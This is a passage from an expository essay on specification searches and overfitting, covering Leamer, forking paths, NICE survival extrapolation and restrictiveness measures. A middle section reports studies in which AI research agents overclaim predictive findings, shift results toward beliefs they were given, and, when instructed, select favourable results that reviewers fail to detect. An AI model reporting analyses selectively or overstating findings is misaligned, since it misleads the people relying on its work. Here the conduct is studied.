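The problem remains even when some of the candidate variables have real effects. Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, simulated such cases and found that in most samples a large percentage of the selected variables was still noise, especially when there were many candidates relative to the number of observations. Adjusted R², which is supposed to allow for the number of variables, was far too high because, like Freedman's second test, it counts only the variables that remain after selection.

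### Why formulas are worse than lists of variables

A search through a list of variables is at least finite. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010) repeats Freedman's experiment on a smaller scale by fitting every possible regression on 20 candidate variables. Each variable is either included or left out, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equations. Anyone who knows the list can calculate this number and correct for it.

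Now suppose the supplier has only one predictor, temperature, but will consider any formula. Allow two basic symbols, t for temperature and c for a constant; three functions, the logarithm, exponential and square root; and the four operations of arithmetic. Every formula is a single basic symbol, a function applied to a shorter formula, or two shorter formulas joined by an operation. If F(L) is the number of formulas with L symbols, not counting brackets, then F(1) = 2 and

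F(L) = 3F(L − 1) + 4[F(1)F(L − 2) + F(2)F(L − 3) + … + F(L − 2)F(1)]

| Symbols in the formula | Number of formulas |
|---|---|
| 3 | 34 |
| 6 | 8,646 |
| 9 | 3.2 million |
| 12 | 1.4 billion |

Formulas with one predictor and nine symbols already outnumber regressions on 20 variables by three to one. The supplier's logistic curve for demand per customer has 12 symbols. Each additional symbol multiplies the number of formulas by more than seven, and this factor approaches 8.7 as the formulas get longer. Many of these formulas are the same curve written in different ways, such as c + t and t + c. Removing the duplicates slows the growth, but it is still exponential.

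The amount of noise that a search can fit grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate formulas. Because that number grows exponentially with the number of symbols allowed, the noise grows linearly with each added symbol. If every formula were a single term with one coefficient to estimate, allowing one more symbol would let the search fit up to about as much extra noise as four more parameters would. The real figure is lower because the formulas overlap, but we can't tell how much lower without knowing which formulas the forecaster tried.

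The search also has no natural stopping point. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, remarks that anyone who would allow a polynomial of degree k would usually allow one of degree k + 1. The same is true of adding another past value to an equation or another symbol to a formula. A forecaster who stops at the first good fit has used the results to decide how long to search, so even a complete count of the formulas tried leaves out those the forecaster would have tried if the fit had been worse.

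Readers of the final forecast don't see this search. They see an equation with three or four parameters, perhaps with a sensible explanation, and such a short equation is normally a sign that the forecaster has fitted little noise. Requiring an explanation doesn't narrow the search much either, as the family of milking-machine curves showed.

### Leamer's account of specification searches

Leamer became interested in this subject as a graduate student at the University of Michigan between 1967 and 1970. The economics faculty were building a forecasting model in the basement and teaching statistical theory on the top floor. The theory assumed that the researcher knew the right model before seeing the data, but in the basement they tried one model after another. He recalls in *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?* that the same people did both, but seemed to change when they went upstairs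 to teach. In his 1978 book, *Specification Searches*, he tried to describe how they built models in practice and to develop a theory that suited it.

In the 1983 article, he wrote that economists often fit "many, perhaps thousands, of statistical models" and report the one or few they like. He accepted that they usually mean well. But standard errors and claims of unbiasedness describe what happens when someone fits one given equation to repeated samples, so they don't apply to an equation chosen by searching.

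In one of Leamer's examples, a researcher expects a coefficient to be positive on theoretical grounds, gets a negative estimate, and then looks for a missing variable whose inclusion makes the estimate positive. Leamer thought such a result should meet a higher standard than usual, because the researcher would not have looked for a missing variable if the first estimate had been positive. He advised people to decide before seeing the data what they would do if the sign were wrong, and to include from the start any variable that this brings to mind.

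Leamer used data on murders in 44 American states in 1950 to show how much a search can change an estimate. A regression on all the available variables implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables were essential and which were doubtful, and calculated the lowest and highest estimates each could obtain by dropping or combining the doubtful ones.

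| Variables the researcher considers essential | Murders prevented per execution |
|---|---|
| Punishment | 0.9 to 22.6 |
| Punishment and economic conditions | 10.2 to 15.9 |
| Probability of execution only | −1.9 to 28.7 |
| Economic conditions | −12.4 to 25.6 |
| Economic and social conditions | −4.1 to 17.3 |

Three of the five could report either that executions prevent murders or that they cause them. Leamer concluded that the data could not settle the question and argued that researchers should publish a range of estimates instead of a single preferred one.

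A reply, *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, objects that his bounds depend only on the usual F statistic for removing variables, so they add nothing to ordinary tests. It also argues that the method is as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. This second objection has some merit, because the ranges depend heavily on which variables the researcher labels doubtful. But readers can dispute those labels when they are published, which they cannot do with an unreported search.

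Looking back, Leamer thinks practice has hardly changed since the days of punch cards, except that computing is much cheaper and researchers have many more unreported models on their hard drives. Glaeser (2006), in *Researcher Incentives and Empirical Methods*, doubts that appealing to researchers' conscience will help, and recommends methods that assume they will search through models.

### Searching with a single test

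A researcher can produce a false fit without trying thousands of models. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) consider someone who runs only one test but would have run another if the data had looked different. They argue that the test's p-value is misleading in the same way as one from an open search.

Suppose gas demand really follows a straight line. The supplier plots the forty points, thinks they bend, and tests a squared term. If the points had looked S-shaped, the supplier would have tested a cubed term instead. Assume that the two terms are uncorrelated and that the supplier always spots the stronger pattern. The chance of a false success is then 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as if the supplier had tested both terms and reported the better one, because looking at the plot took the place of the other test.

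Researchers who search through forms seldom feel that they are searching, because each choice seems to follow from their theory. Gelman and Loken imagine a study testing the theory that context affects how Democrats and Republicans do on a short mathematics test, with questions about either health care or the military. The researcher could explain an effect found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are perhaps more sensitive to context.

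Gelman and Loken find the same flexibility in published work. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, and reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. In the same journal and year, Durante and colleagues compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 in a study of women's voting intentions. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. For example, a result for red alone, or for pink alone, would also have fitted the theory.

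This criticism depends on what researchers would have done with data they never saw, which nobody can check. Gelman and Loken acknowledge that this may seem unfair, but they reply that a p-value is also a statement about data that might have occurred, so anyone who reports one has to say what they would have done with those data. They add that these choices would matter much less if effects were large, samples were big and measurements were accurate.

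The same applies to a functional form with a good theoretical reason behind it. Suppose the supplier sees demand levelling off on the coldest days, correctly recalls that boilers have a maximum output, and chooses a logistic curve. If demand had risen faster in extreme cold, the supplier could have recalled that people leave the heating on all night. Explaining the shape that appeared gives little protection against fitting noise when the forecaster could have explained either one.

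### Searches that do less harm

Using the data a second time is not always a mistake. Spanos (2000), in *Revisiting data mining*, borrows a criterion from the philosopher Deborah Mayo: a claim has passed a severe test if the procedure would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. Someone who shoots at a blank wall and then draws a target around the hole will always appear to be a good shot, so the result is not evidence of good aim. Likewise, when a search continues until some form fits, the fit is not evidence that the form is right.

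Looking for faults in a model is different, because success is not guaranteed. Astronomers used photographs of the 1919 eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight. They used one set of photographs both to form the hypothesis that the sun's heat had distorted a telescope mirror and to support it. Spanos considers this sound because they could reliably distinguish that distortion from other effects. Shalizi's comparison of a line with a smoother also uses the same data to fit a form and to look for faults in it, but a false form can still fail the comparison.

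Some economists think the real fault is choosing the best fit. An article on the economics site VoxEU accepts Lovell's criticism of that practice but argues that properly conducted searches can be productive. Hoover and Perez tested this claim in *Data Mining Reconsidered*, using a data set and nine models similar to Lovell's. Their search started with a general equation and removed terms systematically, checking the result as it went. It clearly did better than the search methods Lovell had examined, although they also documented some pitfalls.

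Their result covers stationary data, whose average and variability stay the same over time, with fairly simple dynamics. It also requires a general equation that includes the true one as a special case. A researcher can write such an equation for a list of variables, but no finite equation includes every formula that a forecaster might try.

### AI agents looking for a predictor

An AI agent can now do the searching and decide whether the result is convincing. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how often such agents find a pattern that isn't there. Liu gave four agents simulated samples, each with 700 months of stock returns and eight possible predictors. An agent could make up to 40 calls to run code or record a model. It then had to say whether its model would predict the next 360 months of returns, which it could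 not see, better than the average of past returns would.

In 110 of the 350 samples, none of the predictors had any effect. In 16% of these, GPT-6.1 Sol still predicted that its model would beat the average. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 34%, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B in 35% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%. For comparison, Liu tested the eight predictors and the average return over the previous 12 months in ordinary regressions, correcting for the nine tests. This procedure found a false relationship in 8% of the same samples.

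The agents did allow for their searching to some extent. Liu reports that in 80 of these samples, the best of the eight predictors passed an uncorrected 5% test 51% of the time. Eight independent tests would give an expected rate of 34%, and the rate here was higher partly because these samples happened to contain unusually many misleading predictors. The four agents' rates of false claims in the same samples ranged from 16% to 42%, so all four were more cautious than someone who simply reported the best predictor.

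In 80 other samples, one predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns. Terra claimed success in 84% of these, Opus in 74%, Sol in 57% and Qwen in 44%, while the corrected test found a relationship in 56%. But Terra and Opus also produced many more false positives than the test. When Liu loosened the test to match each agent's false positive rate, none of the three commercial agents had a clear advantage over it, and Qwen did much worse.

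Liu then added a sentence to the instructions telling the agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had evaluated. He gave this version to the three commercial agents, and ran Sol and Terra again without the sentence in case the companies had changed the models.

| | False claims, no rule | False claims, 5% rule | True detections, no rule | True detections, 5% rule |
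|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
| Corrected regression test | 8% | – | 56% | – |

The rule nearly eliminated false claims, but the agents also missed many more real effects. A stricter standard inevitably misses some. Opus missed no more than necessary, since a regression test with the same rate of false claims would detect about 39% of the real effects. Sol and Terra overcorrected, detecting 6% and 15%, when a test that made false claims only 1% of the time would still detect about 25%.

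The agents' conclusions also depended on what Liu told them about earlier research. In a separate experiment, they read a sentence saying either that previous work pointed to a real signal or that forecasting was very unlikely to work. With the same data, Sol claimed success in 59% of samples after the encouraging sentence and 19% after the discouraging one. The figures were 87% and 34% for Terra, and 61% and 32% for Opus. Some of Terra's models exploited repeated returns in these simulated data, but the gap between its two figures remained large even under Liu's least favourable correction for this.

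The agents' confidence did not help much either. When the commercial agents claimed success in the main experiment, they estimated a 59% to 69% probability of beating the average, but their models beat it only 35% to 48% of the time. A fixed test on the withheld months kept false claims to 5% or less, but it detected only 25% to 28% of the real effects.

The true relationship was always a straight line in one of the eight predictors, so the agents had little to gain from trying unusual functional forms. The experiment therefore measures the danger of searching better than the possible benefit.

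### Steering the conclusion

Liu's agents had no reason to prefer one answer, so Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, differ in giving agents a preference and recording what changed. The agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Claude Code and Codex, two programs that write and run their own analyses, each did the task 20 times under every set of instructions.

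In 20 runs with neutral instructions, Claude Code ran an average of 53 models per run and concluded twice that the data supported the hypothesis. The researchers then told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that agreed best with the hypothesis, and it reported support in 18 of 20 runs. The hypothesis predicts a negative effect, yet the share of Claude Code's estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. Codex changed much less, from 3 supportive conclusions to 5.

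Claude Code rarely reached support for the hypothesis by openly lowering its standards. In 12 of the 20 runs with the new instructions, its plan contained no rule for deciding whether the results supported the hypothesis, and in at least 10 of those 12 it concluded that they did. An agent that ran dozens of models without such a rule could nearly always point to a few that supported the hypothesis. Because the instructions asked the agents to select results this way, the experiment measures how readily they complied and provides little evidence of whether they would do it unprompted.

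Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a subtler approach, telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents changed their methods, but their average estimates hardly moved. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got a different result on the same immigration question and three others, including whether coffee is good for health. They gave agents opposite beliefs and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, seeing the earlier results each time, and then chose one of the 100 to report.

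On immigration, the agents' reported effects differed in the direction of their beliefs, and the gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views. The gap was close to zero in the first round. It grew as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes, the gap was still 40% of its original size.

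In the logs, two agents obtained nearly the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The one with anti-immigration views took it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The other attributed it to differences between countries and added terms to control for them. Such differences are a good reason to add terms, but the first agent had no cause to consider them because it already had the answer it expected.

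Beliefs mattered in only one of the two studies, which may be because the studies used different AI models, but the design of the search may also explain it. Miao and colleagues required ten rounds of searching and a single reported model, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, so a biased choice at the end would not have affected their main measure.

Reviewers could not reliably detect the selection. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports, and most of the human experts on each panel agreed for 78% of a sample of 40 reports. One run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, or less than two cents per model.

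Miao and colleagues propose using the logged models to measure how unusual a reported result is. Their m-value is the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. If human researchers had reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for human researchers and 16.7% for the agents.

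A low m-value can be a sign of selective reporting, but the m-value depends on which analyses the agents tend to try. If nearly all of them fitted straight lines to a curved relationship, the one researcher who used the correct form could have the lowest m-value.

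## Requiring a reason for the form and measuring what it rules out

A long enough search will find some curve that fits. One safeguard against this is to start with a simple default, usually a straight line, and accept a nonlinear or more complex form only if the forecaster can give a reason for it that doesn't depend on how well it fits.

This rule protects a forecaster from the effects of search by preventing them from choosing among lines, logarithms and power laws after seeing the data. Always using power laws would protect them about as well, so the rule doesn't assume that most relationships are straight.

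Some reasons for a functional form protect against overfitting better than others. The gas supplier explained that demand levels off on the coldest days because boilers have a maximum output. This was a weak reason because the supplier could have explained the opposite shape just as easily. The supplier can strengthen it by calculating where demand should level off. A boiler that delivers at most 24 kilowatts can supply no more than 576 kilowatt-hours of heat in a day. Boilers are a plausible cause if demand per household levels off near that figure, but not if it levels off at 150 kilowatt-hours. In that case, the supplier needs another reason or should return to the straight line.

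The improved explanation derives the shape from a mechanism and predicts a number that the supplier can check against the label on a boiler. It also rules out demand that rises faster and faster as the weather gets colder. Such an explanation can still be wrong, as the one behind the 1960 population forecast was, but people can find the mistake by checking the explanation itself.

### Survival curves in drug appraisals

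Britain has used a rule of this kind since 2011. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. It compares a drug's cost with the health the drug adds over patients' whole lives, but most trials end while many patients are still alive. *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data* reports that in NICE's cancer appraisals, the evidence covered 2.9 years on average and the forecasts ran to 25.2 years.

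Companies usually make these forecasts by fitting a curve to the trial data. Each type of curve implies something about the hazard, which is the death rate among patients who are still alive. An exponential curve implies a constant hazard. On a Weibull or Gompertz curve, the hazard can rise or fall but never changes direction. On a log-normal curve, it typically rises and then falls, which leaves a long tail of survivors. A doctor can judge whether patients who have survived five years are likely to be at lower risk of dying than before, without knowing these equations.

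Suppose half the patients are alive when a three-year trial ends. An exponential curve through that point gives an average survival of 4.3 years. A Weibull curve with a slowly falling hazard (a shape parameter of 0.8) gives 5.4 years. During the trial, the two curves never differ by more than five percentage points. Sampling error in a group of 100 patients could easily hide a gap of that size.

Differences of this kind also occur in real appraisals. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* describes NICE's appraisal of pembrolizumab for oesophageal cancer. The committee considered four survival models credible, and their estimates of the drug's benefit ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 quality-adjusted life years per patient. If the extra cost were the same, each quality-adjusted life year would cost more than twice as much under the lowest estimate as under the highest.

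In *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 14*, which NICE commissioned as advice, not formal guidance, Latimer (2011) recommends that analysts compare six standard survival curves and check how well each fits the trial data. Analysts should also justify how each curve extends beyond the trial, using longer records of similar patients, biological reasoning or clinical opinion. Latimer considers this justification even more important than the fit, because the extrapolated part often has a very large influence on average survival. For example, if a registry shows that 10% of patients survive for five years, a curve that predicts 0% or 40% may be unsuitable.

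In an earlier appraisal of a mesothelioma drug, the reviewers rejected the exponential curve and chose a Weibull because American cancer records showed that a small share of patients survived for a long time.

In *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 21*, Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues (2020) ask analysts to plot the projected hazard and explain why it is credible. One of their simulations shows why a good fit is not enough. They generated three years of trial data from a known survival curve, fitted several models, and extended them to 40 years. They ranked the fits by a standard measure that penalizes extra parameters. The two models with the best scores gave the worst forecasts. The Weibull model had the worst score and the best forecast, although that forecast was still far from the truth.

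All the fitted hazards were falling when the trial ended, and they kept falling afterwards. The models therefore predicted that elderly cancer patients would eventually die at a lower rate than healthy people of the same age. Rutherford and colleagues concluded that all the models were unsuitable for estimating average survival. When they added ordinary mortality rates to a flexible model, its 40-year forecast came close to the true curve. Using the same mortality rates that had generated the data made the forecast easier, but even with the wrong country's rates it was clearly better than with none.

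### Do companies give reasons?

Latimer also reviewed 45 cancer appraisals from before the advice. In 32 of them, analysts extrapolated with a fitted curve. They gave some justification in 22 cases, often very brief, and never a full one.

Bell Gorrod, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *A review of survival analysis methods used in NICE technology appraisals*, examined 58 appraisals from the six years after the advice appeared. Two-thirds cited the advice, but few companies followed all of it.

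| What the company did for its forecast of overall survival | Share of 58 appraisals |
|---|---|
| Compared how well the curves fitted, using a standard statistic | 86% |
| Examined the shape of the hazard | 38% |
| Checked the forecast against external data | 40% |
| Checked the forecast against clinical opinion | 48% |
| Followed every recommendation | 7% |

Companies nearly always measured fit, but much less often supplied the outside evidence that the advice was meant to add. The share that used external data rose from 33% in the first three years to 44% in the last three, and the share that used clinical opinion rose from 38% to 56%. NICE's independent reviewers criticized the extrapolation in 71% of the appraisals.

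Gallacher, Auguste and Connock, in *How do pharmaceutical companies model survival of cancer patients?*, reviewed 28 appraisals published in 2017 and found that companies had followed the advice in all of them. Their standard was looser than that of Bell Gorrod and colleagues, who counted a company as compliant only if it had made every recommended check. Gallacher and colleagues accepted submissions that often reported only a couple. In all 28 appraisals, the company said it had considered whether its forecasts were plausible, but only six compared them with external data. The independent reviewers agreed with the company's choice of curve in nine cases. Gallacher and colleagues concluded that the choice "remains subjective".

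Rutherford and colleagues warn that people who judge whether a forecast is plausible after seeing it are prone to personal bias. A company that wants to show a large benefit can fit six curves, pick the most favourable one, and then ask a doctor whether it looks reasonable. The researchers say that asking experts for their expectations in advance might help, but that this has had little testing and would not necessarily remove the subjectivity.

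It is also unclear whether the advice has made forecasts more accurate, because most of them go unchecked. NICE usually plans to review a decision after three years, when longer records may exist. But *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials* reports that these reviews are rarely comprehensive, except for drugs in a special fund for uncertain cancer treatments.

### When reasons are easy to find

A forecaster can search through theories just as they can search through formulas. In *Selection Bias in Economic Theory*, the economist Robin Hanson writes of his own profession that authors, funders and referees often know what answer they want, and that a theorist can keep changing the assumptions until a model gives it. Requiring a theory would then favour people who are good at inventing theories.

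Hanson thinks empirical research has a partial remedy. To learn how alcohol affects health, he would rather use studies of other topics that include alcohol only as a control variable, because their authors had less reason to look for a particular answer about alcohol. He knows of no equivalent for theory, so he suggests basing policy advice on a small set of standard models, mainly supply and demand with externalities and transaction costs. These models can support either heavy regulation or very little, depending on the facts. He admits that it seems a terrible shame to ignore everything else economists know.

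One reader replied that people could still get the answer they wanted by choosing which statistics to put into the standard model. They could, but a fixed list of models at least makes one part of the search finite, as Latimer's six curves do for survival forecasts. However, the right curve may not be on the list. Rutherford and colleagues wrote their document partly because immunotherapy can work slowly and leave some patients alive for many years, which can produce hazards too complicated for any of the standard curves.

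Another response to Hanson is to give a theory more credit for predicting data than for explaining data its author has already seen. Philosophers disagree about whether this is justified. Keynes, in his 1921 book on probability, thought that evidence supported a hypothesis equally well whether someone had proposed the hypothesis before or after seeing the evidence.

In 2004, the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued that successful prediction can be better evidence for a theory than a close fit because of the risk of overfitting. They compared a scientist who fits a theory to all the data with one who fits a theory to some of the data and predicts the rest. Success with the remaining data is evidence that the second scientist did not overfit. The first scientist's close fit provides no such evidence, because overfitting would produce it too. But they thought fitting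 a theory to all the data was a fault only when the scientist had failed to guard against overfitting.

Suppose that in the gas supplier's data, the true coefficient on a squared term is three times the standard error of its estimate from all forty days. A 5% test on those forty days detects the term 85% of the time. If the supplier instead chooses the term using the first thirty days and tests it on the last ten, the detection rate falls to about 32%. So if readers know that the supplier considered no other term, accommodating all the data is better.

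If the supplier tried 20 useless terms, the chance that at least one passes on all forty days is 64%, but a useless term chosen from the first thirty days has only a 5% chance of passing on the last ten. Predicting the last ten days is valuable because readers don't know how the supplier searched.

John Worrall, another philosopher, holds that what matters is whether the scientist used the data to construct the theory, not whether the data or the theory came first. On this view, an old fact can support a theory as strongly as a new one. For example, the supplier may have known the boiler's rating for years, but did not use it to choose the curve, so the rating can still count as a test of the explanation.

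Hitchcock and Sober's argument works best for equations, because statisticians can estimate how much an equation is likely to overfit. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a verbal explanation, so when a forecaster supports a form with a story about boilers or enthusiasm, a successful prediction from that story is especially useful.

### Restrictiveness and completeness

One can measure how much the form rules out instead of judging the reason for it. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026), in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, propose fitting a model to many made-up data sets. If it fits nearly all of them, its good fit to the real data is not surprising.

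The method needs a baseline B, which is a very simple prediction that any sensible model should beat. It also needs a set of eligible data, meaning all the patterns that someone might have expected to see before considering the model. Let f be a pattern drawn at random from that set, and let d(M, f) be the distance between f and the closest prediction that model M can make. Then

restrictiveness = average of d(M, f) / average of d(B, f)

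If the model includes the baseline as a special case, this number lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the model can fit every eligible pattern, and at 1 it fits them no better than the baseline does.

Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with an example in which the predictor has two possible values and the outcome lies between 0 and 1. A data set is a pair of outcomes, one for each value, which can be plotted as a point in a square. Model A allows every point. Model B allows only points where the second outcome is higher than the first. Model C divides the square like a chessboard and allows only points on one colour.

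Models B and C each allow half of all possible data sets. An older measure, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, is the share of possible data sets that a model can fit exactly, so B and C are equally flexible by that measure. But every data set that model C excludes is very close to one that it allows, whereas model B excludes a whole region.

We can calculate model B's restrictiveness by hand, using straight-line distance and a baseline that predicts 0.5 for both outcomes. Half of all random points satisfy the model. For the rest, the distance to the nearest allowed point is the gap between the two outcomes divided by √2. The average over all points is 1/(6√2), or 0.118. Dividing this by the average distance from the baseline, 0.383, gives a restrictiveness of about 0.31. Fudenberg and colleagues obtained about 0.30 by simulation. They obtained 0.02 for model C, and model A has a restrictiveness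 of 0 because it excludes nothing.

A model can be restrictive simply because it is wrong, so they pair this measure with completeness, which uses real data:

completeness = (error of B − error of M) / (error of B − lowest possible error)

The lowest possible error comes from predicting the true average outcome for every value of the predictors. Suppose that forecasting the same gas demand every day gives a mean squared error of 5, the true curve gives 1, and the best straight line gives 1.10. The line reduces the error by 3.9 out of a possible 4, so its completeness is 97.5%. The best models score high on both measures because they rule out many patterns but still allow the one that occurs.

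### Two theories of risky choice

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measures to an experiment in which 179 people gave their certainty equivalents for 25 lotteries, each with two possible prizes. The baseline was each lottery's average payout.

One of the models was a version of prospect theory with three parameters. It values a prize z at z^α and replaces the probability p of the larger prize with the weight

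w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

If all three parameters equal 1, the model predicts the average payout. Lowering γ to 0.5 raises the weight on a 10% chance to 25%, so a 10% chance of $100 is worth $25 instead of $10. Lowering δ to 0.5 instead reduces the weight on most chances, so a 50% chance gets a weight of one third.

The other model was disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to results worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent. It has two parameters, α and a measure of how much people dislike disappointment.

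The eligible data had to meet two conditions. A certainty equivalent had to lie between the two prizes, and it had to rise if either prize or the chance of the larger one rose. Against 1,000 made-up data sets of this kind, the results were:

| Model | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 27% |

Prospect theory captured almost all the predictable variation in people's answers, but it would also have fitted many patterns that nobody has observed. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the theory's content for these lotteries is that people prefer better ones. Disappointment aversion rules out more patterns, but many of those patterns occur in people's actual choices.

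The two measures are easier to compare if we subtract restrictiveness from 1, which gives approximately the completeness a model would achieve on made-up data. Prospect theory's completeness is 95% on the real data and about 72% on made-up data, so it fits people better than it fits arbitrary patterns. Disappointment aversion fits the real data worse than made-up data, with completeness of 27% and about 53%.

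Models of how people play an unfamiliar game did better. The researchers studied 466 games in which each player chose one of three actions. In one model, players expect their opponent to choose at random, and they pick actions with higher expected payoffs more often. A single parameter sets how much more often. This model had a completeness of 73% and a restrictiveness of 0.97, so its success is hard to attribute to flexibility.

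### Why counting parameters fails

A simpler way to judge flexibility is to count parameters. For linear regression, this gives nearly the same answer as restrictiveness. Suppose the eligible data include every possible list of n outcomes between 0 and 1, and the baseline is the best flat line. The made-up outcomes are then independent noise with equal variance, and a regression with p parameters leaves n − p units of it unexplained on average. The flat line leaves n − 1, so

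restrictiveness = (n − p)/(n − 1)

The formula agrees with simulations by Fudenberg and colleagues, who predicted how many households in each of 43 Indian villages would take up small loans. A regression with one predictor and a constant has two parameters, so the formula gives 41/42, or 0.976. With eight predictors, it gives 34/42, or 0.810. The simulations gave the same values to three decimal places.

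They also tested a more elaborate model, in which news of the loans spreads from village leaders through a network of households. It had four parameters, a restrictiveness of 0.93 and a completeness of only 7%. A regression on a single predictor, the leaders' centrality in the network, was more restrictive (0.98) and more complete (26%).

For other kinds of equation, the number of parameters can be very misleading. The physicist Enrico Fermi once dismissed a close fit by recalling John von Neumann's claim that he could fit an elephant with four parameters. In fact one is enough. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a smooth function with a single parameter α that can fit any data set as closely as desired:

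f(k) = sin²(2^(kτ) × arcsin √α)

Here k numbers the observations, starting from 0, and τ is the precision in binary digits. One number stores the whole data set in its digits. In decimal, for example, demands of 0.31, 0.27 and 0.45 become 0.312745. Moving the decimal point two places to the right and dropping the whole number gives 0.2745, whose first two digits are the second observation. Moving it another two places gives the third. Multiplying by 2^(kτ) moves the point in the same way in binary, and the whole-number part doesn't affect the result because the sine repeats.

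Storing the supplier's forty days with eight binary digits each would take 320 binary digits, or about 96 decimal digits. Boué's examples need values of α with up to tens of thousands of digits. The function's restrictiveness is practically zero, and its prediction for the forty-first day depends on digits that the data do not determine.

The rule that each parameter adds σ²/n to the variance does not apply here, because the function is not linear in α. Because the curve passes through every data point, its variance at those points is about σ², as if it had forty parameters instead of one.

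Ordinary models with equally few parameters also differ in restrictiveness. One-parameter versions of prospect theory range from 0.59 to about 0.9, depending on which parameter the researcher keeps. In the games experiment, adding a second parameter to let players differ in sophistication barely changed restrictiveness or completeness.

Comparing versions of one model can show which parameters are worth including. In the lottery experiment, removing either γ or δ from prospect theory raised its restrictiveness to about 0.5. But γ added much more to completeness than δ did, so Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that γ captures something real about how people treat probabilities, while δ may add flexibility in the wrong direction. A version with γ alone was both more restrictive and more complete than disappointment aversion.

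### Choosing the made-up data

Restrictiveness depends on which patterns the analyst considers eligible, and Fudenberg and colleagues accept that there is no single correct choice. They tested how much this choice mattered for prospect theory. Dropping the condition that better lotteries must have higher values raised the restrictiveness from 0.28 to 0.29. Slightly different ways of drawing the made-up data gave a restrictiveness between 0.27 and 0.32.

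Larger changes to the lotteries made more difference to prospect theory's restrictiveness, which was 0.57 for lotteries with three possible prizes and 0.83 for lotteries with six. The same equation can therefore be more restrictive in one setting than in another.

The supplier's straight line is a more extreme case. If any forty demands between 0 and 1 are eligible, the line's restrictiveness is 38/39, or 0.97. If demand must also fall as the weather warms, which seems sensible, drawing evenly from the eligible set amounts to picking forty random numbers and sorting them from highest to lowest. Sorted random numbers lie close to a straight line, so with evenly spaced temperatures the line's restrictiveness drops to 0.02.

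Many falling demand curves are far from straight, including the logistic curve with its floor and ceiling. Such curves are very rare among sorted random numbers, and become rarer as the number of temperatures increases, so the second figure doesn't show that a line fits nearly any falling demand curve.

*Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) replaces this kind of draw with a Gaussian process, which generates random smooth curves. The analyst chooses how quickly the curves vary and can require them to rise throughout. With this method, the analyst can also measure restrictiveness over every possible two-prize lottery instead of a list of 25.

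| Model | Parameters | 25 lotteries | All two-prize lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory (α, γ, δ) | 3 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Prospect theory (α, γ) | 2 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Prospect theory (γ) | 1 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Prospect theory (α) | 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Fudenberg, Gao and You attribute the higher figures to the larger domain. A few parameters can often fit a curve closely to 25 points, but not to a whole surface. But they also changed how they drew the made-up data, and they may have changed the measure of distance. They describe an ordinary distance for this application, whereas the earlier study squared it. The square root of 0.28 is 0.53, so not squaring the distance could by itself explain most of the increase for the full version of prospect theory. Elsewhere they write that their applications use squared distances, so the description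 may be imprecise.

Another of their applications shows how much the eligible set can matter. They examined three standard models of how shoppers choose among breakfast cereals. The models' restrictiveness was between 0.11 and 0.15 when a product's average appeal could depend on its price and other features in any smooth way, but 0.002 or less when only the differences between individual shoppers could take any form. An analyst could therefore correctly describe the same model as somewhat restrictive or almost completely flexible, depending on the set. Readers need to know the set, and why the analyst chose it, before they can interpret the number.

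### Restrictiveness and overfitting

Fudenberg, Gao and You prove that a model's restrictiveness equals the error it would still have after fitting unlimited data without noise, averaged over the eligible patterns and divided by the same error for the baseline. It therefore measures the bias the model would have if the truth were drawn at random from the eligible set. Restrictiveness does not depend on the sample size or the noise, so it does not measure overfitting directly, and the supplier cannot use it to judge whether forty days are enough to estimate a curve.

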